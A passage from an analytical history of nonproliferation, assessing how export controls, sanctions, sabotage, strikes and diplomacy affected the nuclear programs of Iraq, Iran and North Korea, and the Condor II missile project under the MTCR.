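The electromagnetic program is a useful test of whether export controls caused Iraq's delays, because the program ran late even though the controls covered so little of what it needed. Iraqi scientists first separated uranium in January 1986, more than four years after the program began. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav company to build a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and it later began a copy at Sharqat using only Iraqi builders. Iraq planned to have all ninety separators running at Tarmiya by early 1993, but by September 1990 it had installed eight, and they broke down constantly.

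Albright calculates from Iraqi figures that these eight machines produced about 5 percent of their intended output in their best month, November 1990. In total, the separators at Tarmiya and at the main research center, Tuwaitha, made about 1.3 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium and only a few grams of more highly enriched uranium. Those few grams all date from 1989. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the program, said its managers produced them to quiet their critics, and the production records are consistent with that. The main technical problems were badly made parts and unreliable ion sources, which produce the beams of charged uranium.

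Gaseous diffusion failed mostly because Iraq lacked the industry for it. The team approached companies in the United States, Germany, France and Britain for compressors, then tried to copy a British one, but Iraqi engineers could not reproduce its parts. The IAEA thought Iraq had been slow to realize how much industry the method required. Iraq scaled down the diffusion program in 1987.

The laser program offers the clearest evidence of successful denial. Iraqi scientists told inspectors that export controls and voluntary refusals by several suppliers had kept them from getting critical equipment. But the program was also badly organized and low priority, and Iraq had faster options, so blocking it probably did not delay a bomb.

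### German help with centrifuges

Iraq began working on centrifuges in August 1987, when the diffusion team left Jafar's organization and moved to Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad. The team's leader, Mahdi al-Ubeidy, now worked under Hussein Kamel. The team started with an old American design from the open literature and had built a machine by the end of the year, but vibration kept it from reaching the necessary speed.

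In 1988 the team asked for help from H+H Metalform, a German company that already supplied Iraq's arms industry. That August the company brought two German centrifuge experts, Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, to Baghdad with secret drawings of a better machine. Both had worked on centrifuges at MAN, a German firm that had developed them for Urenco. A third German, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied finished rotors, the tubes that spin inside a centrifuge, and helped assemble the first prototype. The prototype ran in the spring of 1990, and the team began testing it with uranium gas that summer.

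Iraq was running a prototype about twenty months after receiving the drawings, while the electromagnetic program had taken more than four years to separate its first uranium. The IAEA concluded that outside help had greatly accelerated the work. Kroenig's data on sensitive nuclear assistance exclude this help because the Germans were private individuals, not a supplier state.

Suppliers obstructed the centrifuge team. German customs officers seized parts at Frankfurt airport. A German company that had trained about twenty Iraqis in 1989 cancelled the next courses because the West German government had become suspicious. Problems with a German export licence delayed a rotor-making machine by several months. Iraq had ordered parts for fifty test centrifuges. Albright reports that tighter controls stopped it from getting a full set, though it got enough to continue its research.

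These refusals had limited effect partly because Iraq had bought early. In late 1988 it began ordering equipment for a centrifuge factory before it had a working centrifuge, knowing that some of the equipment would become useless when the design changed. This let it get many important items before suppliers understood what it was doing.

The UN embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 was much more effective. Iraq was close to having all the machine tools it needed to make centrifuges, and the embargo kept the rest from arriving. The delayed rotor machine got only as far as Jordan. The embargo also blocked equipment for the weapons laboratory at Athir and for a pilot plant for chemical enrichment. But Allied bombing began five months into the embargo, so nobody can say how long the embargo alone would have held up the program.

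### The crash program

By August 1990 Iraq had produced almost no highly enriched uranium, but it had some in the fuel for its French and Soviet research reactors, all under IAEA safeguards. Soon after the invasion of Kuwait, Kamel ordered his staff to take this uranium and build a bomb within six months.

Iraqi chemists took little more than three months to build a plant for recovering the uranium. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990 without learning of the plan. By January 1991 the chemists were ready and waiting for Kamel's permission, but the bombing badly damaged their building before they could start. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

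The uranium in some of the fuel was below weapons grade, and Iraq planned to enrich it further with fifty centrifuges. Iraq had too few imported parts to build them and could not make the missing ones itself. According to Hamza, the designers were also considering whether they could use the uranium without enriching it further.

If Iraq had used the reactor fuel, the date of its first bomb would have depended on the weapon designers' progress. Iraqi officials said the weapon work was about a year behind its original schedule. According to the IAEA, they explained that they had not yet cast full-size uranium parts because imported furnaces were late. The late furnaces made no difference to the date of the first bomb while the material for it was several years away, but they could have delayed a bomb made from the reactor fuel.

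### How close Iraq was to a bomb

In 1988, Iraq planned to have its first weapon by the summer of 1991. Inspectors concluded that it could not have finished one within Kamel's six-month deadline. Several thought it could have built a single device from the reactor fuel by the end of 1991, or perhaps by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining design problems. Losses in turning the uranium into metal might have left too little for a second bomb. The IAEA estimated that using the fuel would have brought the first weapon forward by two years.

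Without the reactor fuel, when Iraq could have a nuclear weapon depended on its enrichment plants. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the program using Iraqi documents and interviews with its scientists. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to Get the Bomb* (2016), she judged that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Others reached roughly similar dates.

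| Who made the estimate | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | First 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Tarmiya | 1994 or later, without "extraordinary" luck |
| IAEA | 1,000 centrifuges in place | About the end of 1994 |
| Albright | Enough home-made material for a first bomb | 1995 |
| Braut-Hegghammer | Nuclear weapons | Mid-1990s |
| Head of Iraq's centrifuge program | 1,000 working centrifuges | 1997 or 1998 at the earliest |

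The last estimate came from an official with an obvious reason to make the program look less threatening, and Albright found no documents to support it. Albright's own estimate may overstate Iraq's abilities, because it assumes Tarmiya would have worked properly by 1995. It also assumes Iraq could have kept importing what it needed. If suppliers had tightened their controls in 1990 without a war, the first bomb could have come later than any of the middle three estimates suggests.

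Iraq's plans also had a serious gap. It was building a factory that could make thousands of centrifuges a year, but had not begun to build a plant to make enough uranium gas for them. By contrast, it finished a large plant to make feed material for electromagnetic separation long before it needed one, and that plant ran for only 72 hours.

### Controls, mismanagement and the strike

Export controls may have had their largest effect in 1981, when they helped persuade Iraq to choose a slower method of enriching uranium. Iraq began work on centrifuges almost six years later. If it had started in 1981 and progressed at the same speed, it might have had enriched uranium almost six years sooner. That is close to the longest delay that controls could have caused on the centrifuge route, and the actual delay was probably much shorter. Iraq had also rejected centrifuges because they seemed too difficult,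 and its team made little progress until German experts arrived. Nothing suggests that those experts would have come in 1981.

For the years after 1987, the evidence supports a delay of only months, at least until the embargo. The separators at Tarmiya performed badly even though few of their parts were subject to export controls, and the centrifuge team advanced quickly even though it relied on imports.

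Mismanagement explains more of the trouble with electromagnetic separation. An extract from Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics*, on the blog The Page 99 Test (2016), describes a progress report that Jafar presented to Iraq's atomic energy commission in April 1987. His office was going to miss a deadline, set two years earlier, for a major advance it had promised Saddam. Pilot trials still gave unreliable results, and Iraq had neglected other methods in order to fund this one.

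Personal rivalry added to the waste. Ubeidy had boasted to Kamel that his diffusion program could separate uranium and, by Hamza's account, blamed Jafar when it failed. But the quarrel also helped Iraq, because it led Ubeidy's team to move to Kamel's organization, which gave them access to the German companies that supplied the army. A more orderly program might have kept everybody working on Jafar's separators.

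Braut-Hegghammer argues that state capacity largely determined how the Iraqi and Libyan programs turned out. According to the Wilson Center's summary of a seminar on her book, *Unclear Physics*, Iraq "almost managed it" while Libya "did not come close". The comparison supports her argument because both countries had money, foreign suppliers and a dictator who wanted a bomb. But Iraq got close despite wasting years, so mismanagement delayed its program without making success impossible.

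The effect of the 1981 strike is harder to judge. Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that it started a secret weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Jafar told inspectors that the bombing was a good catalyst for enrichment and that the program could not have gone ahead without the attack. His account suits Iraq's official claim that it had no weapons plans for the French reactor. Iraqi scientists had also been studying enrichment before the strike, so it probably expanded and sped up existing work.

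How much time the strike gained depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. The Iraqi estimate of its plutonium output was a quarter of the Israeli one, so if the Israeli figure was enough for one bomb a year, the Iraqi figure was enough for one every four years. Iraq would have had to produce the plutonium under inspection and keep getting reactor fuel from France. It also had no reprocessing plant large enough to recover the plutonium, although it might have built one if the reactor had survived. The strike therefore closed off a slow and risky route to a possible bomb in the 1980s, and Iraq responded with a much larger program that might have produced one in the mid-1990s.

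The strike may still have delayed the program, because the plutonium route could have worked sooner. But it is a poor model for delaying a program without serious drawbacks. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such attacks can halt a program temporarily but also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

### What the imports show

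Arvid Lundy, a Los Alamos engineer who had worked on export controls for fifteen years, spoke to an NSG meeting about Iraq's nuclear program. He said that "virtually every item needed for the program was imported" and that many of the countries present, including his own, had been unwitting suppliers (Lundy 1998, *Nuclear Export Controls and the CTBT*). This overstates how much Iraq bought ready-made, since it designed its own separators and made many parts at home, but it is closer to the truth if it includes the materials and machine tools used to make those parts.

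In the same talk he argued that controls do slow programs down, citing Pakistan, whose "rate of progress" seemed to him to depend on how quickly it could get supplies. He did not make that claim about Iraq, and because he worked on export controls, he had a professional interest in their success. But his two observations are compatible, since a program that imports nearly everything can advance quickly while suppliers are careless and is vulnerable once they stop selling. Iraq's centrifuge team benefited from careless suppliers until August 1990, then began to suffer from the loss of imports.

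The discoveries in Iraq hastened the NSG's 1992 rules on dual-use items. By Lundy's count, about half of these items are on the list because of their use in building the weapon itself. The IAEA began strengthening its safeguards in 1993 and later negotiated agreements with individual states that give its inspectors much greater access to information and sites.

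## The nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea both bought centrifuge technology from the Khan network, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on both in 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that year. IAEA head Rafael Grossi estimates that it now has a few dozen warheads (Cyprus Mail, *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*, 2026). Iran has no known nuclear weapon.

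Export controls on centrifuges are only part of the reason Iran has no nuclear bomb. *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that, according to the IAEA and Western governments, Iran had an organized weapons program only until 2003. North Korea made its first bomb with plutonium from a reactor it had built at home. Centrifuge controls could not have delayed that bomb, so it is not evidence that denial failed.

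### Iran's slow start

Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings from Khan's associates in 1987. In April 2006 it announced that a small cascade at Natanz had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. Iran took nineteen years to get that far, while Pakistan, using much the same design, had gone from Khan's stolen plans to highly enriched uranium in eight.

Iran voluntarily suspended enrichment for part of that time, under an October 2003 agreement with Britain, France and Germany. The suspension lasted until early 2006, apart from a short interruption in 2004. Excluding those roughly two years, Iran still took about nine years longer than Pakistan, even though Pakistan's milestone was harder to reach.

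Supplier refusals may explain part of the difference. During the 1990s the United States tried to persuade other governments not to sell Iran complete plants. Russia dropped a planned centrifuge plant in 1995 but kept building the Bushehr power reactor. In 1997 China agreed to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran and cancelled a plant for making uranium gas.

The Chinese withdrawal probably caused little delay. Iran kept the plans, built the plant itself, and was making gas there by 2004, before it had enough working centrifuges to use much of it. Losing the Russian enrichment plant mattered more. If Russia had finished it by about 2001, Iran would have had industrial enrichment some five years before its own first cascade worked. But the plant would have been under inspection, like the one Brazil wanted from West Germany.

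The centrifuge's design was also a problem. Montgomery writes that the Iranians knew it was poor but could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Like Libya, Iran was hampered by flawed plans and worn parts and was slow to set up its own manufacturing. Buying from smugglers caused some of these problems, and Iran did so because legitimate suppliers would not sell it centrifuges. Denial therefore contributed to both the bad design and the shortage of parts, and the nine years cannot be divided neatly between them.

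The purchases also helped expose the program. In August 2003, inspectors announced that they had found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, according to a timeline from the television station KTVZ. Iran said the traces came from contaminated equipment it had bought abroad. This was largely correct, but by saying so Iran effectively admitted that it had foreign suppliers. It did not name them in the account of its program that it gave the IAEA that October.

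### The better machines

Iran received drawings of Pakistan's second, more productive centrifuge in the mid-1990s. It later told inspectors that it had done no work on them until 2002. The IAEA doubted this, but if it is true, Iran, not its suppliers, caused about seven years of delay.

After that, Iran had trouble getting high-strength steel and carbon fiber that were good enough for centrifuges. Few companies make these materials, and the NSG's dual-use list covers the relevant grades, so they are much easier to control than ordinary machine tools. By November 2013 Iran had installed about 18,000 first-model centrifuges but only about 1,000 of the next model. Trouble importing materials is a likely reason for the gap, although the newer machine was also harder to make.

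Iran took about eighteen years to get from the drawings to those first thousand machines. It was inactive for seven of those years and suspended work for about two more. It would have needed some of the remaining nine years in any case, so controls could have delayed the better centrifuges by several years.

Export controls delayed Iran's ability to make a bomb less than they otherwise would have, because Iran made up for the poor quality of its old centrifuges by building a great many of them. This was expensive because it required much larger halls and constant repairs. It was possible only because Iran had learned to make most of the parts at home.

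IAEA inspectors' counts, rounded here, show how the number of centrifuges changed at Iran's main enrichment plants.

| Date | Enriching uranium | Installed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 4,900 | 7,200 | Rapid expansion at Natanz |
| November 2009 | 3,900 | 8,700 | Sabotage under way |
| November 2010 | 4,800 | 8,400 | Recovery |
| November 2013 | About 10,000 | About 19,000 | Just before an interim nuclear deal |
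| From January 2016 | Up to 5,060 | Up to 6,104 | Limits under the 2015 agreement |

The last row gives the agreement's limits on the first model, not a count. Since February 2021 the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so it could not tell how many Iran had in storage even when its inspectors still visited the enrichment plants.

### Sabotage and killings

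Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz by interfering with their control equipment. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. Analysts at Albright's institute estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

The inspectors' counts are consistent with that estimate. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by about 1,000 between May and November 2009, and a year later it was almost back to its old level. If Stuxnet caused the whole drop, it delayed the growth of Iran's working capacity by about eighteen months. The actual delay was probably shorter, because these centrifuges often broke without sabotage and Iran was still installing new ones throughout 2009.

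Stuxnet and export controls could reinforce each other, because losing 1,000 machines hurts a program more if it cannot buy materials to replace them. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the Khan network's centrifuges helped the saboteurs, so Iran's choice of supplier made it vulnerable in a way a home-grown design might not have.

The effect of killing scientists is much harder to estimate. Attackers killed four people connected with Iran's program between 2010 and 2012, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work before 2003, was killed in November 2020. Israel killed more than a dozen scientists in June 2025. Such losses can matter a great deal if the dead had tacit knowledge that nobody else had. But Iran's enrichment program was already large, and it kept growing after the earlier killings.

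Iran also responded to attacks by expanding its nuclear program. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament ordered more enrichment and less cooperation with inspectors. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records. That April, sabotage cut the power at Natanz, and within days Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran might eventually have taken these steps anyway to bargain against American sanctions, but the attacks probably led it to take some of them sooner. That has to be weighed against any delay the attacks caused.

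### The agreement and Iran's own restraint

The 2015 agreement removed about 13,000 centrifuges from use, thirteen times as many as Stuxnet is thought to have destroyed. It also extended the margin from two or three months to the one year described earlier. Iran put the machines into monitored storage instead of destroying them, so the effect was easy to reverse. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

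Sanctions probably helped bring about the nuclear deal with Iran, but mainly by cutting oil sales and blocking bank accounts rather than by withholding parts. The loss of oil sales might have led Iran to negotiate even if it could have obtained all the steel it wanted for centrifuges.

Iran's restraint on weapons work makes any delay harder to estimate. Piotrowski (2026), in *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*, reports that American intelligence believed Iran had decided not to renew the weapons program. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that the IAEA said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program when Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025.

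If those assessments are right, Iran was not trying to finish a bomb after 2003, so controls could not have delayed one. Controls could still affect how quickly Iran would be able to build a bomb if it changed its mind. They may also have influenced the decision to stop, by making a secret program look slow and likely to be discovered. But in 2003 the United States had just overthrown the government of neighboring Iraq, supposedly over weapons of mass destruction, and that gave Iran's leaders a more pressing reason for caution.

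| Cause | What it affected | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier refusals and export controls | First enrichment plant; better centrifuges | Possibly several years each, overlapping with bad design and management |
| Iran's suspension, 2003–2006 | Enrichment | About 2 years |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | Number of working centrifuges | Up to about 18 months |
| Killings of scientists | Expertise | Unknown, and partly offset by Iran's response |
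| 2015 agreement | Centrifuges and uranium stocks | About 3.5 years of limits, from January 2016 to mid-2019 |
| Strikes since June 2025 | Enrichment plants | At least 17 months without confirmed enrichment |

These figures measure different things, so adding them does not give the delay to an Iranian bomb. The suspension and the agreement have the clearest effects, because both have known dates and inspectors saw the machines stop.

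### Iran after the strikes

Export controls had never completely stopped Iran from enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating there. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials later said the damage had stopped the country's uranium enrichment.

The strikes left it unclear what happened to the uranium Iran already had. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. Murphy reports that, by an IAEA yardstick, the 60 percent material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Piotrowski gives a similar figure of eight or nine weapon cores within a few months, but says the stock might be enough for twenty or more under ideal conditions.

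The IAEA believes that much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance. The day before the bombing began, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day of the first strikes but have not yet seen it. In November 2026 the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

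A new war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. Between the start of the war and early June, inspectors returned only to the power station at Bushehr.

A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum that allowed sixty days for talks on the nuclear program and sanctions. The deadline passed on 17 August without an agreement, according to Xinhua's *Iran's nuclear industry never stopped* (2026). In October, US Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity. Iran's security council secretary, Mohsen Rezaei, said in November that Iran would not send any of its enriched uranium abroad, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave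 Country* (2026) reports. Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by then, but the nuclear dispute was unresolved.

Export controls can do very little about uranium that Iran has already enriched, but they may matter more for rebuilding. The Security Council's earlier resolutions against Iran, which include bans on nuclear-related supplies, came back into force on 28 September 2025, though Iran, Russia and China consider this legally void. If the strikes destroyed Iran's centrifuge workshops, it may need foreign machine tools and materials again, and suppliers' refusals could delay it. But if enough workshops or stored centrifuges survive, Iran could build another plant with far fewer imports. Nobody outside Iran can tell which is the case, because inspectors had already lost track of its centrifuges four years before the bombing.

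### North Korea's home-built reactor

North Korea began running a small reactor at Yongbyon in 1986, using a British design from the 1950s that had long been public. The reactor ran on natural uranium, which North Korea mines, so the country didn't have to import enriched fuel. It built its own reprocessing plant nearby to separate the plutonium. Its engineers had gained experience from Soviet training and an earlier Soviet research reactor, but by the 1980s supplier states had few essential items left to withhold.

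Diplomacy delayed North Korea's plutonium program for much longer than export controls did. In 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern power reactors. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor the freeze, which covered the working reactor, the reprocessing plant, a fuel factory and two larger reactors.

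When the freeze began, North Korea had recently unloaded a full core of used fuel from the reactor. It left that fuel under inspection until the agreement collapsed, reprocessed it in 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. If it would otherwise have reprocessed the fuel in 1995, the agreement delayed that plutonium by about eight years. It may have delayed the first bomb by less, because North Korea might have separated enough plutonium for a weapon before 1994. In that case, design work or the government's caution held up the test.

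The freeze also had a lasting effect, because North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, even after it ended. Together, they had a planned electrical output fifty times that of the small one, and completing them could have given North Korea far more plutonium than it has ever produced. The conditional offer to supply reactors therefore restrained the program more than refusing to supply them had, at least while the bargain held.

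The agreement broke down after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of running a secret centrifuge enrichment program. By the end of the year the United States had stopped the fuel oil shipments, and North Korea had expelled the inspectors and begun to restart the reactor.

Montgomery points out that Khan's technology did not bring the 2006 test forward. But the discovery of the centrifuge purchases helped end the freeze, and the fuel that North Korea then reprocessed probably supplied the plutonium for the test. The network may therefore have hastened the first bomb through its political effects. However, the agreement behind the freeze was already in trouble by 2002, because the promised reactors were years late and the new American administration disliked the deal.

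### From imported tubes to home-made centrifuges

According to Lewis and Lair's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, Khan gave North Korea centrifuges of the better Pakistani type in exchange for missiles. In the early 2000s the country was still importing parts and materials, including aluminum tubes, for its own copies. Intelligence agencies could tell from the tubes' dimensions that North Korea was building centrifuges, and in April 2003 the authorities stopped a shipload of German tubes on its way there.

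Denial had its best chance of delaying North Korean enrichment during this period. Montgomery thinks that better use of the intelligence about the tubes could have constrained the program. He may be right, but other orders had already got through, and it is unclear how long a complete ban on tubes would have delayed a country that was learning to make its own parts.

Kemp and Joshua Pollack, an American expert on North Korea's weapons, later looked for signs of this learning in the country's technical publications and state media. They concluded that North Korea was probably making the main centrifuge parts itself by 2009. If so, its foreign purchases would have left little trace from then on, and suppliers would have had few orders to refuse. The evidence is indirect, since no outsider has inspected the workshops. A factory that makes finished parts may still need imported steel, chemicals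 or spare parts for its machine tools.

In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, a hall at Yongbyon that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges. Kroenig's data put Pakistan's first help to North Korea about thirteen years earlier. By that measure, North Korea took longer than Pakistan but less time than Iran, which started with a worse centrifuge. North Korea's secret plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, may have been working before the Yongbyon hall, in which case North Korea took less than thirteen years.

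### What UN sanctions changed

The Security Council banned nuclear-related trade with North Korea after the 2006 test and tightened the sanctions several times over the next eleven years. John Park and Jim Walsh studied their effect in *Stopping North Korea, Inc.* (2016), using interviews with defectors who had worked for the state companies that bought goods abroad. They found that sanctions had pushed more of the buying into China. The added risk raised the fees that private Chinese middlemen could charge, and the higher fees attracted more capable ones. Park and Walsh concluded that North Korea had in some respects become better at buying what it needed.

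Sanctions may still have burdened North Korea despite this finding. A government that pays higher fees can buy less with the same money, and goods that pass through several companies may arrive late. The study also relied heavily on a small group of defectors and came out before the toughest sanctions, imposed in 2016 and 2017, had taken full effect. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent in 2018, which left North Korea's government with much less legal income.

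North Korea nevertheless kept building enrichment halls. Lewis and Lair estimated the capacity of each one in 2025 from satellite images and from photographs of visits by the country's leader, Kim Jong Un.

| Enrichment hall | Year completed | Capacity, kg of highly enriched uranium a year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson | 2003 | 73 | 73 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 37 | 110 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 49 | 159 |
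| Yongbyon, third hall | 2022 | 37 | 195 |
| Kangson annex | 2024 | 37 | 232 |

(The running totals are rounded separately.) By these estimates, about two thirds of the capacity is in halls that North Korea completed after UN sanctions began, including almost a third of the total in the two halls that it completed after the sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Sanctions did not prevent North Korea from roughly tripling its capacity, though it might have built faster without them.

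The estimates assume the halls are full and the machines run all year. Their dates are for when each building was finished, not when enrichment started. If Kangson got most of its centrifuges only after North Korea could make its own, even more of the growth happened under sanctions. The Kangson annex seems to have started operating only in January 2026, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

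The same Reuters report describes another new building at Yongbyon that could hold up to 28 cascades. That matches the middle of three scenarios Lewis and Lair had drawn up for the building, in which it would add 85 kilograms a year. This would raise total capacity to about 317 kilograms a year, more than a third above the 2025 figure. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that North Korea also finished the outside of a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant in October 2026.

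Estimates of the uranium North Korea has already enriched are less certain. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants every day, and cited an estimate of up to 2,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Running every hall at full capacity from the year after its completion would have produced nearly 2,900 kilograms by the end of 2025, or about 2,400 if Kangson started only in 2011. The estimate Chung cited is possible, but only if the plants ran at well over half their capacity for many years. No inspector has been in the country since 2009 to check.

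North Korea has also continued its plutonium program. Grossi has reported a rapid increase in activity at the old Yongbyon reactor and increased activity at the reprocessing plant, according to Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*.

Enforcement of the sanctions has meanwhile weakened. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that investigated violations. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the Security Council's committee on the sanctions had no chair by that month because members could not agree on who should run the Council's committees that year. By then North Korea had probably been making its own centrifuges for seventeen years, so the weaker enforcement may have made less difference to enrichment than to its other imports.

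### Where imports still mattered

| Stage | Need for imports | Apparent effect of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's first enrichment plant | High | Probably years of delay, along with a poor design |
| Iran's mass production of its first centrifuge | Lower, after it learned to make the parts | Small, since numbers rose to about 18,000 |
| Iran's better centrifuges | High for special materials | Possibly several years of delay |
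| North Korea's plutonium | Low | Little; the 1994 agreement had more effect |
| North Korea's first centrifuges | High until about 2009 | Some delay, of unknown length |
| North Korea's later enrichment halls | Low | Little sign of delay |

In both countries, controls had more effect while engineers still needed foreign parts or materials than after they had learned to make their own. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from two countries, and the reasoning is partly circular because observers infer self-sufficiency from a program's growth under sanctions, then use it to explain why sanctions failed. A better test is whether particular shortages delayed particular machines. The evidence from Iran's advanced centrifuges is reasonably good by this test, because their numbers did not grow while those of the older model, which needed fewer special materials, did.

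Neither country became self-sufficient quickly. Iran took almost two decades to get from its first drawings to a working cascade, and North Korea took roughly twelve years to go from the first Pakistani help to making centrifuge parts at home. Suppliers had those years to obstruct both programs, but for much of that time they either did not know about the purchases or, as with the Khan network, watched without stopping them.

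## Missile programs under export controls

North Korea and Iran built long-range missiles as well as nuclear plants, although the main Western suppliers had agreed in 1987 to withhold missile technology. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan gave up missile or rocket programs in the decade after that agreement. These four had mostly relied on Western companies or Western goodwill, while North Korea and Iran could buy from sellers outside the agreement.

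### What a ballistic missile needs

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. It needs an engine or solid-fuel motor, an airframe to hold the fuel, a guidance system to steer it while the fuel burns, and a reentry vehicle to protect the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.

The airframe is usually the easiest part of a missile for a country that already builds aircraft. Liquid-fuel engines have intricate pumps and valves, but engineers can copy them from an imported missile. Solid-fuel motors are simpler but hard to manufacture, because the factory must cast a large mass of propellant without cracks or gaps. Armies like solid-fuel missiles because crews can store them fueled and launch them quickly. Accurate guidance is difficult, though a nuclear warhead can miss by a long way and still destroy part of a city. Reentry becomes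 harder as range increases, because the warhead comes down faster.

Making all these parts work together takes flight tests. Graham and Mistry (2006), in *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation*, write that early American rockets went through 30 to 50 tests before deployment, while those of France, Israel and India went through 5 to 12. The first tests of multistage missiles almost always failed. North Korea deployed its single-stage Nodong after one test. A country that buys a proven missile also benefits from the seller's testing, so a willing seller can save it years.

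### The range and payload threshold

The MTCR's strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, on how a Pentagon working group chose these numbers in 1983. A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group based the distance on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread.

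MTCR guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these systems and their main parts, such as complete stages and guidance sets, whatever the purpose. The guidelines ban exports of the factories that make them. Members review a longer list of dual-use items, including propellants and test equipment, case by case. Under a "no undercut" policy, if one member refuses to sell an item, the others are supposed to refuse too. After inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads, members extended the strong presumption in 1992–1993 to missiles of any size meant for weapons of mass destruction.

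The Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines, like those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, are voluntary, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. The seven founding members were the United States, Canada, Japan and four West European countries. The Soviet Union was not a founding member, and about a dozen countries already had its Scud, a short-range liquid-fuel missile. According to Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012), the negotiators had given up on stopping the Scud's spread before they announced the regime.

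### Condor II

The clearest success that the MTCR's supporters claim is the end of Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) traces the project to Argentina's defeat in the 1982 Falklands War, after which the air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. Condor II was meant to carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 1,000 kilometers. Iraq agreed to provide just over three quarters of the money, and Egypt acted as a middleman. Twenty West European companies and more than 150 of their engineers contributed motors, guidance and launchers. By 1990 Argentina had a production plant and five prototypes.

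The MTCR committed the governments of West Germany, France and Italy, where the main suppliers were based, to stop such exports. The United States also acted directly against the network. In 1988 it charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, with conspiring to export missile materials, and he later admitted illegally exporting carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Owen Sirrs, who has written a history of Egypt's missile programs, thinks the indictments essentially broke up the network. Egypt withdrew in 1989.

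Money for the missile ran out at about the same time. Iraq stopped paying in 1989, after its war with Iran had drained its finances. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimated that finishing the missile alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion. Argentina was already behind on its foreign debt, and its inflation reached 40 percent a month that year.

Argentina ended the project for political reasons. In September 1989 American officials told President Carlos Menem that Argentina could lose American credits and funding if the project continued. Menem overruled his air force and told President Bush a year later that the program had stopped. Argentina shipped parts abroad for destruction, joined the MTCR in 1993 and gained access to American computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems.

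Supplier refusals probably did real damage to the project, because Argentina had relied on European companies for guidance and control and still had major problems with both when it stopped work. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the missile never flew. But the government was nearly bankrupt and had lost its main investor, so it might well have abandoned the project even if every European company had stayed. The plant and prototypes also show that work continued for some time after the MTCR began.

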